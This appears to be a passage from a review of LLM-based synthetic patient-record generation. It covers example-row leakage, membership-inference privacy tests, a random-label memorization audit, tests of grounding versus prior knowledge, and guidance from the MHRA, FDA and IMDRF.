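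Example rows in a prompt can also leak into the output. For the textbook curves, Xu and colleagues found exact copies of example rows in GPT-4o's output, and they warn that an instruction not to copy doesn't reliably prevent this. They tried adding noise to the real rows before putting them in the prompt, relying on the stated knowledge to correct the errors. With noisy oxygen data, the output's average distance from the nearest real row was 1.06. Adding the column ranges to the prompt reduced this to 0.61, close to the 0.57 that clean examples gave without added knowledge.

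Statistics are safer than records, but they can still reveal data about individual patients. The highest blood glucose among children with long stays is one child's measurement. A clinic that puts the age range of its six sick patients in a prompt reveals the ages of the youngest and the oldest.

Average scores can also hide the patients at greatest risk. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) compares the privacy tests of four record generators, including PromptEHR and HALO from the diagnosis-code benchmark. All four teams had reported attacks with an accuracy or AUROC of about 0.5, roughly chance. But the tests defined a match differently, and one counted the closest half of the records as training data regardless of distance. If an attacker tests 10,000 training patients and 10,000 others, identifies 20 training patients with certainty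 and guesses the rest, the expected accuracy is 50.05%. That score looks safe even though the attack exposed 20 patients.

Stibbe and colleagues also cite a 2025 consensus framework by Pilgram and colleagues, which warns that similarity between records is not a valid substitute for measuring identity disclosure. This weakens the privacy evidence from Alomari, who relied on distances between synthetic and real records. Koul and colleagues propose limiting the risk of re-identification to 1%. If this is an average over all patients, a hospital with 10,000 patients could expose 100 of them and still meet the limit.

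### An audit with random labels

The alternative that Stibbe and colleagues proposed in November 2026 tests whether a generator has memorized individual patients. Before training, the developer adds a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record, with equal numbers of each. The label has nothing to do with the patient's health, so the model can learn it only by remembering that patient. After training, the developer gives the model each record without its label and compares the model's scores for A and B. If z_true is the score for the correct label and z_other the score for the wrong one, then

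π = σ(z_true − z_other) and μ = 2π − 1

where σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. If the model gives the correct label 90% and the wrong one 10%, μ is 0.8. If it gives them the reverse, μ is −0.8. Without memorization, the average should be about 0.

To check that the audit works, the team deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients. The mean μ was 0.969 for these patients and −0.002 for 28,560 patients the model had never seen. Given a long enough part of a training patient's history, the model also continued the record almost perfectly. Its continuations were much less accurate for unseen patients.

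This result is weak evidence about generators trained in the usual way. The model had about 42 parameters per training token. If it were trained on roughly 230,000 patients, the number the team designed it for, it would have about 0.2 and could not memorize most of them, though it might still memorize a few unusual ones. Because nearly all training patients scored close to 1, the experiment also can't show whether a higher μ means an attacker could extract more of a patient's record.

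The score is less reliable for a single patient than for a group. The model was often very confident about the labels of unseen patients but wrong as often as right, so one high score can be luck. Stibbe and colleagues therefore count how much more often the model is confidently right than confidently wrong. Another option would be to add ten random labels to each record instead of one, since the chance of guessing all ten correctly is about 1 in 1,000.

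The audit requires access to the training process, so a hospital could use it when fine-tuning its own model. It would not detect copying from examples in a prompt, because the model receives those records directly.

### How to tell grounding from prior knowledge

Random labels are also facts that a model can't have learned in pre-training. A study of grounding needs target data that contain such facts. Four kinds of test can help separate grounding from prior knowledge.

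One test is to run the same prompt with and without target data. Pelusi and colleagues did this in the lock-in experiments, and Xu and colleagues did it for descriptions. Barr, Quan and colleagues did something close to it when they added statistics to a description of the Seoul surgery data. The comparison of Patient-Zero with direct prompting is not such a test because it changed the whole procedure. The model, the sampling settings and any filter should stay the same, because a filter that uses real data could otherwise make ungrounded output look grounded. A hospital could also run the prompt once with its own statistics and once with another hospital's. If its own statistics don't bring the output closer to its patients than the other hospital's do, the model is probably not using them.

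A test could use a target that differs from common knowledge, such as the public table with an altered diabetes rate suggested in the previous section. Recasens and colleagues came close to this test with their skewed examples, as did Gupta and colleagues with biased coins. A clinic could use a copy of its own records, altered so that a disease of old age mainly affects young adults. The test's weakness is that a model might follow ordinary records better than such strange ones.

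When researchers know how a cohort's data arose, they can check relations that a small real sample can't confirm. Kuo and colleagues did this with simulated heart patients, though for generators without pre-trained knowledge. Xu and colleagues used known equations, which let them measure errors even where the model had no examples. They showed GPT-4o only part of a surface with many small bumps. The error outside that part was 1.62 without added knowledge, 2.23 with the column ranges and 0.44 with a description. The ranges showed that more data existed but not what they looked like, and the model seems to have filled the gap with the pattern it had already seen. The clinic could get the same kind of error if all its sick patients were over 50 and the only knowledge it added was that ages range from 18 to 90.

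A private site's records are unlikely to be in a model's pre-training data, so a good match can't easily come from recall. Peng and colleagues used a private cohort for their retinal classifier to test whether generated images were useful elsewhere, not whether a generator could adapt. To test grounding, researchers could generate data for a private site before and after giving the model the site's statistics, then compare both sets with held-out records from the site.

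Random variation limits all four tests. Even two random halves of a clinic's real records differ, and the distance between them shows how close a generated set can reasonably come to the real records.

### Guidance from regulators and expert groups

*Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific advice. It presents an expert group's questions for companies that use synthetic tables to develop medical AI. The group was convened by the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, and the PHG Foundation, a health policy organization. The document is not official MHRA guidance, and it doesn't cover images or free text.

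The group bases its advice on fidelity, representativeness and transparency. It distinguishes four levels of reliance on synthetic data, from adding them to a large real dataset to using them as the main evidence. The clinic would be at the third level if it used its 60 records to generate more. In most cases, the group advises against relying only on synthetic data, and it expects less reliance on them for riskier devices. It also recommends checking artificially enlarged datasets against available real data and with human experts, and collecting more data after the product is on the market.

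Reich and colleagues also prioritize fidelity over privacy measures such as adding noise during generation. They would protect patients by restricting access to the data instead. This is reasonable for a medical device, since a wrong risk estimate can hurt patients, but a hospital that wants to share records openly would lose much of the advantage of synthetic data.

In its questions about data quality, the group asks companies to compare single columns and relations between columns with the real data. It doesn't ask them to compare the generator's output with and without the target data. It asks whether they added outside information to reduce bias, but not whether the generator itself introduced any. A company could therefore answer the questions on data quality without finding out what a foundation model's prior contributed.

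Other bodies are at an earlier stage. FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* describes a US research program, not guidance for companies, on the possibilities and limits of adding synthetic data to patient datasets. Yalic's *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a white paper from a European industry task force, lists benchmarking standards among the open problems and calls for shared benchmarks. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026), a team led by Virginia Tech has published a statistical tool for checking whether AI-generated images are accurate enough for clinical trials.

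The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has drafted a broader document on AI in medical devices, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which it describes as neither regulation nor guidance. The risks it lists include a mismatch between the training data and the clinic where the device will be used, poor calibration when conditions differ from those of the validation study, and a possible decline in performance when an outside company changes the general-purpose model inside the device. The same could happen to a hospital that generates records with a commercial model. A new version may have a different prior, so the hospital would have to repeat its comparison with real patients after each update.
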